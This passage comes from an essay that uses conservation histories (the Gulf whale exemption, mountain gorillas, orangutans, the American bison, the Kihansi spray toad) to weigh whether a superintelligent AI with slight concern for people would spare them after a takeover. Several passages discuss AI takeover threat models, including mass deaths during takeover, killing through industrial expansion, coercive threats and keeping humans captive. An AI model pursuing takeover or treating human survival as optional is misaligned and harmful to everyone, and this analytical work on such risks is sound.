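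An AI could also distinguish between keeping people alive and giving them rights they could enforce against it. Christiano's and Greenblatt's estimates cover what it would take to keep people alive, which may be very little, but not what an AI might lose by granting those rights. If an AI judged that it would lose too much, it could withhold the rights and keep people alive only for as long as it chose.

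### The courts and the new meaning of "harm"

The exemption soon ended the existing cases, because the Act no longer applied to Gulf drilling and the adequacy of the fisheries service's opinion no longer mattered. On 29 April the Louisiana judge withdrew his order that the service redo the opinion (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Drops Order to Redo Whale Study After ‘God Squad’ Action*, 2026). In late June the Maryland judge dismissed the environmental groups' case as moot (Farah, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis after ‘God Squad’*, 2026).

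Challenges to the exemption itself have moved slowly. Eight were pending in three courts in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘God Squad’ Species Case Filed in the Wrong Court, DOJ Argues* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *W&T Offshore, Energy Group Seek Review of ‘God Squad’ Exemption* (2026) reports that an oil company and an energy trade group were among the petitioners. They may have challenged a decision in the industry's favour because filing early in a friendly circuit can influence which court hears the case.

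The critics argue that Hegseth's finding had no rational basis, that the exemption was too broad, and that the committee skipped steps the Act requires. In its *Amended Complaint* (2026), the Center for Biological Diversity argues that a defence secretary cannot waive the Act's safeguards just by saying "national security". The government has mainly argued that the Center sued in the wrong court. By late October, the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Center For Biological Diversity v. Burgum* showed no ruling on whether the exemption was lawful.

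The drilling programme has kept growing. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Third Gulf Oil Lease Sale Held Without Environmental Review* (2026), the government auctioned rights to more than 81 million acres of the Gulf in August, and environmental groups sued over the sale on 17 November. Three days later, WORLD's *Court kills fourth lawsuit challenging Gulf oil drilling* (2026) reported another defeat for opponents of drilling.

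The rules that apply outside the Gulf have also changed, with a court tightening them and the administration loosening them. On 30 March, the day before the committee met, a federal court struck down four provisions of the section 7 regulations and restored the versions from before 2019, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). In September the administration narrowed the meaning of "harm". Regulations had long defined it to include destroying habitat in ways that kill or injure protected animals, and the Supreme Court had upheld that definition in 1995. When officials proposed dropping it in 2025, they argued that the Act is best read as covering only acts directed at the animals themselves.

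Bittel, writing for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which is suing over the Gulf exemption, gives the example of a pond that holds the last fish of a species. He pictures a rule under which spearing the fish would still be illegal but filling in the pond would not. The example slightly overstates the change, because section 7 still stops federal agencies from destroying habitat that the government has designated as critical. The change matters most on private land, where a federal agency may not be involved.

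The same gap could be fatal to people. An AI that kept a promise never to attack anyone could still kill people as a side effect of industrial expansion, for example by boiling the oceans. Greenblatt estimates that such expansion is the most likely way for AIs to wipe out humanity.

### Who can take the promise back

Congress wrote the Act and could still override it, as it did for a single dam in 1979 after its own committee had refused an exemption. The national security clause goes further because it lets one official set the Act aside, and on the committee's reading no other official may refuse. The clause had been in the law since 1978, so although nobody used it for nearly half a century, protected species were never as secure as *TVA v. Hill* had made them sound.

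A superintelligence might be better at keeping its word. Congress can't bind later Congresses, and a new president may care about different things, whereas an AI could perhaps design itself and its successors so that a commitment to humans was very hard to remove. It would also be less tempted to break the commitment if keeping it took only a billionth of its resources. On the other hand, the whale lost its protection during a war, when officials thought they could not accept any risk to the oil supply. Christiano worries most about war between AIs for much the same reason. A promise that takes almost no resources to keep in peacetime could become a burden when rivals are fighting over who gets everything.

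Americans also had independent courts, which for several years forced the government to take the whale seriously. People living under a superintelligence might have no institution with comparable power over it, though, unlike whales, they could argue their own case. The whale's only representatives were the people who sued on its behalf, and Hegseth cited their lawsuits as the reason for the exemption.

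## Mountain gorillas and the other great apes

People can read a gorilla's face much more easily than a whale's, and the great apes are humans' closest living relatives. If the powerful give better treatment to weaker beings that resemble them, apes should be doing well.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell used gorillas to illustrate a risk from AI. He pointed out that their ancestors accidentally gave rise to the human line, and that gorillas now have only the future that humans allow them. He asked whether humans could stay in charge of their own future alongside machines more intelligent than themselves, and called this the "gorilla problem". It is mainly a warning about losing control, and even gorillas whose numbers are growing lack control over their future. Whether humans let apes live is a separate question, and the record is mixed.

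### Guards and vets in the Virungas

Mountain gorillas live only in Uganda's Bwindi forest and on the Virunga volcanoes, where Uganda, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo meet. By 1981, poaching and forest loss had reduced the Virunga population to about 250. The poachers were mostly after antelope, but gorillas got caught in their snares.

*Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011) compared two levels of protection using records from 1967 to 2008. Rangers patrolled the whole area and removed more than 1,500 snares a year. Some groups were also habituated, meaning people had approached them calmly and repeatedly until the gorillas lost their fear. By the end of the study, each habituated group had its own team of guards all day, and vets treated any member with a life-threatening injury or illness.

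The researchers then recalculated the growth of the habituated groups under different assumptions:

| Groups | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Habituated, as recorded | 4.1% |
| Habituated, if people had killed none of them | 4.6% |
| Habituated, without treatment for snare wounds | 3.4% |
| Habituated, without any veterinary treatment | 2.2% |
| Unhabituated | −0.7% |

Over the study's 41 years, 100 gorillas growing at 4.1% a year would become about 520, while 100 shrinking at 0.7% would become about 75. Vets stepped in 112 times, and their work accounts for at most 40% of the difference in growth between the two kinds of group, assuming that every gorilla they treated would otherwise have died. Robbins and colleagues attribute most of the rest to the guards, who kept poachers away. Even so, people killed 26 habituated gorillas during the study, and militias shot 15 of them.

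Nobody assigned gorillas to the two kinds of protection at random, and many of the co-authors worked for the organisations that provided it. But the researchers checked whether the guarded groups lived in better places, and found no sign that food supply or group size limited how well females bred. The habituated groups also grew faster in all five intervals between censuses.

The researchers measured the effort in staff rather than dollars. The Virungas had more than 50 field staff per 100 square kilometres, over 20 times the global average. Across the gorillas' 450 square kilometres, that comes to at least 225 people for about 400 gorillas, or more than one for every two animals.

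The two populations totaled 1,063 in the most recent complete counts, from 2015 in the Virungas and 2018 in Bwindi. In Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026), a Ugandan wildlife official said that preliminary data from a new census showed further growth. Mountain gorillas moved from critically endangered to endangered on the Red List in 2018.

### Relatives that did worse

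Grauer's gorilla lives in eastern Congo and belongs to the same species as the mountain gorilla, so the two are equally close to humans. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) reports that its numbers have fallen by roughly 60% in about 20 years, to fewer than 7,000. WCS's *New Study Offers Hope for Critically Endangered Gorillas* reports that an earlier study had estimated a loss of almost 80%. The estimated loss shrank because surveys covered more of the forest. The head of the Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund pointed out that this did not mean there were more gorillas.

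Much of the Grauer's gorilla's range has been too dangerous to guard. Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe's *Gorilla Journal* (2025) reports that patrols in Maiko National Park, which covers 10,300 square kilometres, logged 1,351 person-days in the first half of 2025, an average of seven or eight people a day. Guarding the park as heavily as the Virungas would take more than 5,000 staff. Hardly anyone monitored the park's central sector, where rebel groups hunt, dig for gold and train fighters.

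Mountain gorillas were easier to protect partly because there were so few of them. Robbins and colleagues note that intensive care works best for small populations of ground-dwelling animals that don't range far and are easy to find. It has also worked for some Grauer's gorillas. On Mount Tshiaberimu, where only eight remained, conservationists released four rehabilitated females in late 2024, and Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe reports that this cut the group's extinction risk to below 1%. Elsewhere in Congo, gorilla numbers have held fairly steady for two decades in two community-managed reserves.

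Orangutans show that a lot of money may not be enough to stop a decline. In *Effectiveness of 20 years of conservation investments in protecting orangutans*, Santika, Sherman and colleagues (2022) found that governments, charities, companies and communities spent about $1 billion on orangutans between 2000 and 2019. All three species are critically endangered and still declining. Erik Meijaard, one of the researchers, said in Orangutan Republik's *How many orangutans does $1 billion save?* (2022) that despite this investment people had "still managed to lose 100,000 orangutans".

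Without the spending, the losses would presumably have been worse. Cardiff University's *One billion dollars not enough to halt orangutan decline* explains that the researchers compared each activity with doing nothing. Santika and colleagues found that protecting habitat, patrolling and public outreach gave the best returns.

The $50 million a year was about 0.8 millionths of world output over the period, so humans spent most of Christiano's millionth on orangutans alone, though some of it paid for forests that people valued for other reasons. It did not cover the full cost of keeping orangutans, which includes the timber and crops that people would have to give up. *The Costs of Exclusion* (2007) describes the Malaysian state of Sabah, where about 60% of the 11,000 orangutans lived outside protected areas, in forests that local people and companies were using. Along one of the state's main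 rivers, logging and farming had destroyed more than 80% of the original forest.

Mountain gorillas also occupy land that people want. Up to 820 people per square kilometre live around the Virungas, and at that density the gorillas' habitat could hold nearly 370,000 people. But the habitat is only about 20 by 20 kilometres, so protecting the gorillas takes far less land than protecting orangutans across Borneo and Sumatra.

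If the gorilla population keeps growing, it may need more room. In one part of the Virungas, the number of groups per square kilometre tripled within a few years of 2006. Groups met and fought more often, males killed more infants, and population growth slowed. Rwanda has committed to restoring some of the parkland that farmers cleared between the 1950s and 1970s, which is a larger concession than leaving existing forest alone.

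### Gorillas that pay their way

Nearly 20,000 tourists visited habituated gorillas in Rwanda in 2008, bringing the park service about $8 million. That is about $20,000 per year for each gorilla in the Virungas, even counting those in the other two countries. Tourism helped pay for the guards and created local jobs, and communities in Uganda now receive a share of gorilla trekking revenue. Robbins and colleagues think that gorillas survived the region's wars partly because all sides knew the animals were valuable. People there also did not traditionally eat gorillas, which helped.

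So the recovery does not by itself show concern for gorillas. A government that cared nothing for them might still guard them for the income, as a farmer protects cattle. That income depends on tourists liking gorillas, but people can want to look at an animal without caring whether it gets what it wants. Tourists can also give gorillas fatal diseases. Rules require visitors to stay at least seven metres away, but allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reports that a new assessment found gaps in how Uganda and Rwanda enforce visitor rules.

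Financial return doesn't fully explain why people protected the gorillas. Charities also paid for staff, and their contribution mattered most during armed conflict. Rangers protected even the unhabituated gorillas, which no tourists came to see. The number of these gorillas still fell slowly, but Robbins and colleagues think the patrols prevented a much worse loss. People seem to have cared enough to pay for ordinary protection without a return, but it is less clear that they would have paid for a guard for every two gorillas.

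Humans might have some similar value to an AI, for example if it wanted to study them. That would add to *w* whether or not the AI cared about them, but only while the AI remained interested.

### How many extinctions people have prevented

Conservation has saved many species that bring in much less money than gorillas. Bolam and colleagues asked experts which birds and mammals would have died out without help. According to Ladle and colleagues, Bolam's group estimated that extinction rates would have been 2.9 to 4.2 times as high without conservation. This means people prevented about two-thirds to three-quarters of the extinctions that would otherwise have happened. Ladle and colleagues think the estimate is almost certainly too low because it includes only clear cases. It leaves out species that people helped before they were close to extinction and species that survived because someone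 protected their habitat.

Conservation seems to have done much less to slow decline than to prevent extinction. *Measuring trends in extinction risk*, a 2025 review, reports that land vertebrates would have deteriorated at least a fifth faster without conservation. That figure is also an underestimate, but the difference makes sense because keeping a few dozen animals alive takes much less land than keeping a species common. *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species*, also from 2025, found that targeted work had prevented extinctions but that relatively few species showed signs of full recovery.

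That pattern supports the claim that an AI with slight concern for people would keep some of them alive, but it gives less reason to hope that most would survive.

Even among birds and mammals, many species in extreme danger got no help. *Inevitable fates?*, a 2026 study, covers 141 species whose wild populations had fallen below 50 at some point since 1950. Only 57% received any conservation attention, and 36% received direct help, such as captive breeding or the control of invasive predators.

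### Whether people care more about their relatives

Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, tested the effect of kinship in an online survey of 3,500 people, using photographs of 52 species, including animals, plants and fungi. Each person saw 22 random pairs. For every pair, some people chose the organism whose feelings or emotions they thought they could understand better, and others chose the one they would save first if both were in danger of death.

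A species' score was the probability that people would choose it over another species picked at random. Scores for understanding ranged from 0.12 to 0.91, and scores for saving ranged from 0.08 to 0.79. Both were lower for species whose last common ancestor with humans lived longer ago. The two scores were closely correlated (0.87).

The decline levelled off among organisms whose lineages split from ours more than roughly 600 million years ago, although the estimates are imprecise. People felt about equally unable to understand plants, fungi and the relatives of jellyfish, none of which has a recognisable head or front end.

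Miralles and colleagues think people respond to visible features that resemble their own, and that species closely related to us have more of them. Ragusa (2025), in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, lists some of these features, including faces, eyes, voices and ways of moving. He also cites the hormones involved in bonding, and the pets and children's stories that make mammals familiar from an early age.

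People were much less willing to save the tick than its score for understanding would predict, and much more willing to save the oak. The researchers suggest that people dislike parasites, and that trees may benefit from their size, long lives and symbolic importance. People were also fairly willing to save the great white shark, considering that it is a dangerous fish.

Choosing between photographs is easy, and the survey doesn't show what anyone would give up for the animals they chose. People also had to pick one animal from each pair, so a low score means that they usually picked the other animal, even if they wanted to save both.

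The survey fits the bias in funding towards mammals, but the apes show that resembling humans gives a species only limited protection. Mountain gorillas recovered while Grauer's gorillas declined, though both are equally like humans, because of differences in guards, money and land.

### Whether likeness would help humans with an AI

An AI trained on human writing might find people more familiar than people find gorillas, because it would have read billions of human sentences and learned to produce similar ones. If concern depends on recognising parts of oneself in others, such an AI could recognise itself in human concepts, arguments and jokes. Knowledge may also increase concern where resemblance is weak. Ragusa writes that people often feel more compassion after learning about the intelligence of octopuses or the cooperation of bees.

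Humans also have an advantage that gorillas never had. AI developers choose the training data and can try to make a system care about people, even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that developers don't yet know how. The gorillas' ancestors did not design humans and could not influence what humans would care about.

An AI, however, would lack most of what Ragusa thinks produces the human response. It has no body, bonding hormones or childhood among people, and it shares no ancestors with them. It could learn from text that humans feel tenderness towards a baby's face without feeling anything similar itself. Whether training could produce concern in some other way is part of the wider dispute about where human concern comes from.

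Understanding people well would not guarantee that an AI would want to save them either. In the survey, understanding and willingness to save usually went together, but every participant was human, and human brains might link the two in a way that an AI would not. The tick was an exception even among these participants. An AI that saw people as a threat or a nuisance might understand them perfectly and still want them gone.

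People wanted to save the oak although they could hardly imagine what it might feel, so a mind very unlike ours might value humans for reasons other than resemblance. The survey therefore gives little reason to think that an AI's strangeness alone would doom people, or that training on human writing would save them.

Even if likeness did carry over, it might not be enough to protect humans. Orangutans are among humans' closest relatives, and they lost much of their forest because it was accessible and immediately usable. Earth could be just as convenient for an AI, since its first factories would be here.

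## The American bison and the few people who saved it

Orangutans kept declining while people spent $1 billion on them. The American bison recovered from about a thousand animals, although very few people tried to save it. An AI's concern for humans might likewise belong to one small part of its mind, or to one AI among many, so it matters whether a caring minority is enough to protect us.

### The slaughter

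According to the National Bison Association's *Bison by the Numbers*, North America once had 30 to 60 million bison. William Hornaday, chief taxidermist at the US National Museum, gathered evidence from railways, fur dealers and hunters, and estimated that about 5.5 million were left by 1870. The first transcontinental railway had just split them into a southern herd of about four million and a northern herd of about 1.5 million.

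More railways soon crossed the southern range, so hunters could send hides east. A hide sold for only about a dollar, but one man could shoot 40 to 60 animals in a day. Richard Dodge, an army officer, used a railway's freight records to estimate that white hunters killed about 3.2 million bison from 1872 to 1874. More than half of those animals went to waste. Native hunters and settlers brought the total to about 3.7 million. By 1875, only about 10,000 of the southern herd remained.

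The northern herd lasted until another railway reached it in the early 1880s. One dealer estimated that hunters shipped 200,000 hides and robes in 1882, 40,000 in 1883 and a single carload in 1884. Many hunters bought supplies for the autumn of 1883 without realising that the herd had gone.

Hide hunters killed most of the bison, but some politicians welcomed the slaughter because the Native nations of the plains depended on the animals. WWF describes the destruction as a means of subduing those nations. In an 1874 debate, a congressman recalled the interior secretary's view that Native people could not be "civilised" while bison remained on the plains.

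Congress tried to stop the slaughter. In June 1874 both houses passed a bill that would have barred non-Native hunters in the western territories from killing female bison or more males than they could use. President Ulysses Grant never signed it. The House passed the same bill in 1876, by 104 votes to 36, but it died in a Senate committee.

Hornaday thought that a tax of 50 cents a hide could have paid for enough wardens to protect the bison, and that the country lost perhaps 20 times as much wealth as saving the herds would have cost. If he was right, Americans had good reason to protect bison even if they cared nothing for them. But each hunter did better by shooting an animal before somebody else did. AIs racing one another for resources could face the same problem.

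Hornaday counted 1,091 bison as of 1 January 1889: 256 in captivity, 200 in Yellowstone National Park, 85 elsewhere in the United States and about 550 in northern Canada. He had doubts about the Canadian figure, half of the total, because it relied on old reports. He also expected hunters to kill all 85 unprotected American animals within five years, since a bison's head was now worth far more than a hide had been.

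Hornaday had hunted some of the last bison himself. In 1886 the museum sent him to Montana to collect skins and skeletons before the animals died out, and his party left about 15 alive in the area. An AI that valued a record of humanity might likewise respond to our scarcity by killing some of the last people for specimens.

### The rescue

A few cattle ranchers had started private herds with calves caught in the wild. Charles Goodnight began catching bison in Texas in the late 1870s at his wife's urging. Stroupe, Forgacs and colleagues (2022), in *Genomic evaluation of hybridization in historic and modern North American Bison*, trace modern bison to five private herds and two wild ones, in Yellowstone and northern Canada. They think the species might have gone extinct without the ranchers.

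Some ranchers mainly wanted profit and crossed their bison with cattle to breed a more valuable animal. This would not count as kindness in Christiano's sense, but it kept the bison alive.

By 1903 there were 1,753 bison, according to Hewitt's *The Coming Back of the Bison*, so the recovery had begun before any organised campaign. In 1905 Hornaday, by then director of the Bronx Zoo, helped found the private American Bison Society. Two years later the zoo sent 15 bison by train to an Oklahoma reserve that Congress had paid to fence. The society also raised money to buy bison for a second reserve, in Montana.

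Yellowstone's herd needed help from the ranchers too. Poachers had reduced it to 23 known survivors, according to SciTechDaily, and in 1902 the park brought in privately owned animals from Montana and Texas.

The National Park Service's *A Bottle Full of Bison* reports that all living bison descend from fewer than 100 animals, though another estimate goes as high as 500. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service counts about 20,500 plains bison in conservation herds and 420,000 in commercial ones. According to WWF, conservation herds hold no more animals than they did in 1935. *Patterns of genetic variation in US federal bison herds* (Halbert and Derr, 2008) reports that bison occupy less than 1% of their historic range.

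Most of the recovery since then has therefore come from farming. The National Bison Association estimates that Americans slaughtered about 80,000 bison in 2023, nearly four times the number of plains bison in conservation herds. Native News Online reports that more than 25,000 bison now live on tribal lands, where some nations raise them for food and to revive cultural practices.

The rescue also changed the bison through crossbreeding with cattle. Stroupe and colleagues found cattle ancestry in all 25 bison whose genomes they examined. UC Santa Cruz's *Decoding the North American bison’s genome to better inform conservation efforts* (2026) describes a larger study that used bison from before the crossbreeding as a baseline. That study found cattle ancestry in only about a third of modern bison, where it made up less than 2% of the genome.

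A Canadian government scheme in the 1920s had a greater effect. Officials moved about 7,000 plains bison into a park that held the last 1,500 or so wood bison, a separate subspecies. The two interbred, and wood bison herds now have between 7% and 64% plains ancestry. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that an AI preserving humans would want to edit them, but the Canadian officials changed the wood bison considerably without wanting to.

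### When a minority is enough

If a mind is like Christiano's economy of smaller agents, the bison's recovery suggests that only a few of those agents need to care. In a country of more than 60 million people, a few ranchers and campaigners saved the species after a majority in Congress had failed to. The ranchers could act without anyone's agreement, but the bill that the majority supported needed the president to sign it and thousands of hunters to obey it.

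The people who saved the bison also needed some to be left. A few were enough because bison breed well in captivity, and humans could probably recover from a small population too. Some of the last wild bison survived by hiding in rough country far from the ranches, but people could not count on a superintelligence to overlook them.

Ranchers could own the bison they saved, and campaigners could buy more. An AI that cared about people could similarly pay its rivals to leave people alone. The price should be low if killing everyone would increase the rivals' resources by only a billionth. But the AIs would have to keep their agreements, which might be difficult during a war. Poachers shot most of Yellowstone's bison even though the law already protected them.

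Land for the reserves was cheap, largely because the government had taken it from Native nations. The bison then needed little more than grass and a fence. A single AI might be able to protect people in shelters, but it couldn't keep Earth habitable without cooperation from every other AI powerful enough to ruin it, for example by boiling the oceans.

The majority also had little reason to object. By 1907 hunters had run out of wild bison to sell, and the army had defeated the Plains nations, so a few fenced animals were in nobody's way. People object when bison need more room. The National Park Service limits Yellowstone's herd to 6,000 because Montana restricts where they can winter outside the park. If the herd exceeds that limit, the service plans to reduce it to below 5,200.

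Competing AIs might tolerate a small human population on similar terms. But humans might build another superintelligence, and that possibility would give the AIs a reason to object which the bison's neighbours never had.

A caring drive within a single AI might have less influence than a caring person in a society. Goodnight could spend his own money on bison whatever his neighbours thought, but a minor drive affects what an AI does only if the AI gives it some weight when dividing up resources. The bison's survival is therefore better evidence that one caring AI among many could save people than that one caring drive inside a single AI could.

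### Too late for most of them

Concern for bison had little effect until most of the killing was over. By Hornaday's figures, the population fell by 99.98% between 1870 and 1889. If an AI reduced humanity by the same proportion, about 1.6 million people would be left, and the claim that an AI would keep some people alive would still be true.

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that if industrial expansion does not wipe out humanity, the takeover itself would kill about 25% of people in expectation. He is very unsure, and thinks the toll could range from almost nobody to most people.

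Christiano expects weaker AIs to kill more people, because it would be harder for them to win without killing. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many. In the comments beneath *But why would the AI kill us?*, he adds that weak AIs might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threats.

The bison's losses were far greater than 25%, but they are a poor guide to how many people would die in an AI takeover. Hunters killed bison for their hides, which they sold, so they had a reason to keep shooting until hardly any animals were left. An AI trying to take over would gain from killing people only while doing so improved its chances. Greenblatt points out that sparing people might even help it, for example by keeping human allies on its side for a while.

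The bison are more useful as evidence about when slight concern makes a difference. Protecting them in 1874 would have meant restraining a profitable trade and giving up an advantage over the Plains nations. By 1907 a rescue required only a few animals, some land and a fence. An AI with slight concern for people might also wait until its power was secure before acting on that concern, which would be too late for anyone who had died in the takeover.

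### Correcting for the species that died out

Bison are a favorable example because some survived long enough for people to rescue them. The passenger pigeon, another North American species that hunters killed in enormous numbers, died out in 1914. To estimate how weaker species usually fare, we need to count the losses as well as the recoveries.

Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), attempted this as part of a wider search for base rates for AI risk. He began with the large animals that died out shortly after humans arrived, between about 40,000 and 4,000 years ago. He also used a projection of how many of today's mammals will die out within a century.

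Freitas-Groff then allowed for the possibility that humans are unusual. Other apes and monkeys are also intelligent compared with most animals, but he knew of no extinctions they had caused. He therefore divided the human figures by the number of great ape species (eight) or primate species (450). For genera, which are groups of related species, he divided by four or 72.

| Share lost | Human figure | Averaged over great apes | Averaged over primates |
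|---|---|---|---|
| Large-animal species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large-animal genera | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34.1% | 4.26% | 0.08% |
| Today's mammal species (projected) | 15.9% | 1.99% | 0.04% |

He added estimates for mammals that people had introduced to islands. Each predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while plant-eaters had no effect.

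To turn these figures into a risk over 50 years, Freitas-Groff had to decide how quickly a superintelligence would act. If it moved at the pace of a biological species, he counted human-caused losses as zero, because they took far longer than 50 years. If its speed depended on how much computation it could do, he counted them in full. He gave weight to both possibilities.

The resulting estimates range from 0 to 67%, with a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.69% and a weighted geometric mean of 0.524%. A more detailed section of the same document gives these means as 8.24% and 0.907%. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and invites readers to try other weights.

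The choice of average matters a lot. Suppose we give equal weight to just two of his figures, the 50% of large-animal species lost after humans arrived and the 0.11% he gets by averaging over all primates. Their arithmetic mean is about 25%, but their geometric mean, calculated from the odds as he does, is about 3%. The geometric mean is lower because tiny estimates affect it much more than they affect the arithmetic mean, which depends mostly on the largest estimates.

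Dividing by the number of primates makes sense if we want to know what usually happens when a more intelligent species appears. It makes less sense once we assume an AI takeover, because no other primate has gained such power over the rest. The undivided human figures, about 16% to 67%, fit that situation better.

Even those figures don't directly show whether a powerful agent would spare a weaker species when it would lose almost nothing by doing so. Researchers still disagree about how much a changing climate contributed to the early extinctions. The hunters also needed the meat, and probably had no way of knowing when they were killing the last of a species.

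## The Kihansi spray toad and life in captivity

The bison needed little more than fenced grassland to recover, with some help from a zoo-bred herd. The Kihansi spray toad was harder to save because it lived only in the mist of one Tanzanian waterfall. When a hydropower dam diverted most of the water, zoos on another continent kept the species alive in tanks. This is a success by the standard of the inequality, since the powerful paid and the weaker beings survived. But an AI might keep people alive on similar terms, so the terms of the toads' survival matter too.

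### The toad and the dam

The toad is bright yellow and about two centimetres long, and its young are smaller than a grain of rice. Its whole range was less than two hectares of wetland in the Kihansi Gorge, where spray from the falls kept the air cool and wet.

Tanzania began building the Lower Kihansi power plant in 1994, with loans and grants from the World Bank and European donors. *Conservation Efforts of Kihansi Spray Toad Nectophrynoides asperginis*, by Nahonyo, Goboro and colleagues, says the plan that followed the environmental assessment dealt mainly with nearby communities and the upstream area that the reservoir would flood. Biologists found the toad in 1996, when construction was well under way. Mongabay's *Toad on brink of extinction, scientists race to study amphibian* (2005) says construction continued without interruption.

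The plant started up around 2000 and cut the river's average flow from 16 cubic metres a second to 2, as Mtui, Haule and colleagues (2026) report in *Monitoring the Prevalence and Distribution of Chytrid Fungus*. Engineers installed sprinklers to replace the lost spray, but CPSG's *Kihansi Spray Toad* reports that nine months passed before they worked, and the wetlands dried out. In November 2000 the government let American zoos collect about 500 toads in case the species died out in the gorge. The table combines counts from Mtui's and Nahonyo's teams with later ones from the World Bank's *Implementation Completion and Results Report* (2020).

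| Date | Toads in the gorge | Toads in captivity |
|---|---|---|
| Before the dam | about 20,000 | none |
| November 2000 | falling | about 500 |
| Mid-2001 | fewer than 1,500 | |
| Early June 2003 | more than 20,000 | |
| Mid-June 2003 | a handful | |
| 2009 | none; listed as extinct in the wild | more than 5,000 |
| December 2015 | about 54 | about 6,000 in US zoos alone |
| End of 2019 | perhaps 445 | about 12,000 |

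The sprinklers seem to have worked, since the toads recovered within two years. Then nearly all of them died within weeks. The main cause was probably chytrid, a fungus that has wiped out amphibians on several continents. Researchers found no trace of it in 107 preserved amphibians collected in the area between 1998 and 2002, so it had probably only just arrived. Nobody knows how it got there. The World Bank says people walking through the gorge may have carried it in. Visitors in those years included the people trying to save the toad.

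Other things went wrong at about the same time. The sprinklers failed in 2003, according to the conservation group Amphibian Ark. Nahonyo and colleagues add that the dam's operators had flushed out sediment containing pesticides from upstream farms, and that predatory ants had invaded the wetlands.

The zoo colony nearly died out too. Its numbers fell for four years, to a low of 72, according to *The Kihansi Spray Toad's Journey Back Home* (2015) from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund that paid for much of the later work. Keepers had to learn what to feed the toads and how to control their parasites. In The World's *Endangered spray toads return to Tanzania* (2016), a keeper at Toledo Zoo remembers having about 12 toads in a colony that grew to almost 4,000.

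The Kihansi spray toad exists today because people took 500 toads into captivity while there were still thousands. Australian officials waited to try the same with the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a bat, until they could find only one.

### What the builders kept and what they paid

The power company kept about seven-eighths of the river's water. The water drops 850 metres to the turbines, so each cubic metre per second of flow generates 7.45 megawatts. That is five to nine times as much as at three other Tanzanian plants listed by Nahonyo and colleagues. The World Bank says the plant could supply about 15% of the country's electricity.

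This made it expensive to leave even a little water for the toads. *Tanzania* (2006), an evaluation by KfW, a German development bank that helped finance the plant, puts the cost of protecting the gorge at about $15 million, plus $8.2 million a year in lost electricity sales. The evaluators questioned whether a country with so much poverty should pay this.

Tanzania's economy was then worth roughly $18 billion a year, so the lost sales alone came to about 450 millionths of it. Christiano claimed only that humans would give much more than a millionth of their resources to all weak beings together. Tanzania, a poor country, was giving up hundreds of times that minimum for one small gorge. Few conservation cases seem to better support the claim that the powerful will pay to keep weaker beings alive.

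Concern for the toads was only part of the reason. Tanzania had signed an international treaty on biodiversity, and the lenders had reputations to protect. The same water supports a wild coffee plant that scientists hope to use in breeding disease-resistant crops. According to River Resource Hub's *World Bank Reports Discloses Serious Environmental Damage from Tanzanian Dam*, a World Bank review included doing nothing as one of three options.

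The people in charge kept the dam. After building it, they paid to limit the damage, which KfW judged irreversible. The power company has also been paying for the toads' upkeep in American zoos. An AI with slight concern for people might behave much like this, taking nearly all of what they live on and then paying for their care.

### Back to the gorge

In August 2010 the first hundred toads flew home first class to a breeding centre in Dar es Salaam. Biologists began releasing toads in the gorge in October 2012. By December 2015 they had released 5,416, of which an estimated 54 were still alive.

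Six months before that estimate, the GEF had called the project an "unprecedented success" and said that more than 6,200 toads were living in their natural habitat, about a thousand more than the total it said had been released. The World Bank's figure of 445 is also uncertain because it comes from a rough assessment of toads inside protective enclosures. Only 50 to 100 lived outside them. The project had aimed for a self-sustaining population of 1,000.

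Nahonyo and colleagues suspected that the toads had lost the skills they needed to survive in the wild. A spray toad lives for two or three years, so the ones going back were the sixth or seventh generation in captivity. They had grown up with regular meals, medicine and no predators, and might not know how to find food or avoid crabs and snakes.

In February 2022, researchers tested whether the toads were starving. They put 1,000 captive-bred toads in the gorge, in ten mesh cages that local insects could enter. They also gave the toads in nine cages laboratory-reared food, gradually reducing the amount to nothing. The tenth cage got only some extra local insects for the first two weeks. Within four months 93% of the toads had died, and within six months 98% had, with or without the laboratory-reared food.

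Hunger was therefore probably not the main cause. Mtui's team found chytrid in 14 of 44 amphibian samples from the gorge, including four of the five from spray toads. Two years before the trial, the World Bank had reported no evidence of the fungus there. Other local frogs carry it without becoming ill, so it is likely to stay in the gorge. REPAD's *Nectophrynoides asperginis Poynton, Howell, Clarke & Lovett, 1999*, an entry in a database of recent extinctions, still classes the toad as extinct in the wild because the released animals depend on human help.

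By the time of Mtui's paper, the programme had released about 24,000 toads. Mtui and colleagues want the releases to continue, partly because a few toads bred in the cages and their descendants might eventually tolerate the fungus. They also say that releases prevent overcrowding in the breeding centres. The policy is reasonable for the species, but a released toad will most likely die within months.

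### Species that exist only in human care

In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Donal Smith and colleagues examined the nearly 100 species, including the toad, that had become extinct in the wild since 1950. More than half were plants. Roughly a dozen of the species had since returned to the wild, and about as many had died out completely in human care.

The Arabian oryx has made one of the best recoveries. Hunters killed the last wild ones in 1972, but zoos and private collections had kept some, and releases began in Oman ten years later. Captivity did not save the tree snail *Partula turgida*, whose last member died of a parasite at London Zoo in 1996.

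Smith's team found that most of the surviving animal species had captive populations started by only a few animals, and that most populations were still too small to be secure. Many of the plants depended on a few botanic gardens. Only a minority had seeds in a seed bank, where seeds can survive for decades without being grown.

Returning a species to the wild is also difficult when its original habitat still exists. *Long-Term Conservation Management of the Endangered Canarian Lizards* describes two lizard species that breeding centres in the Canary Islands have kept for decades. The centres now hold 216 lizards of one species and 330 of the other, but most attempts to release them in new places have not produced lasting populations.

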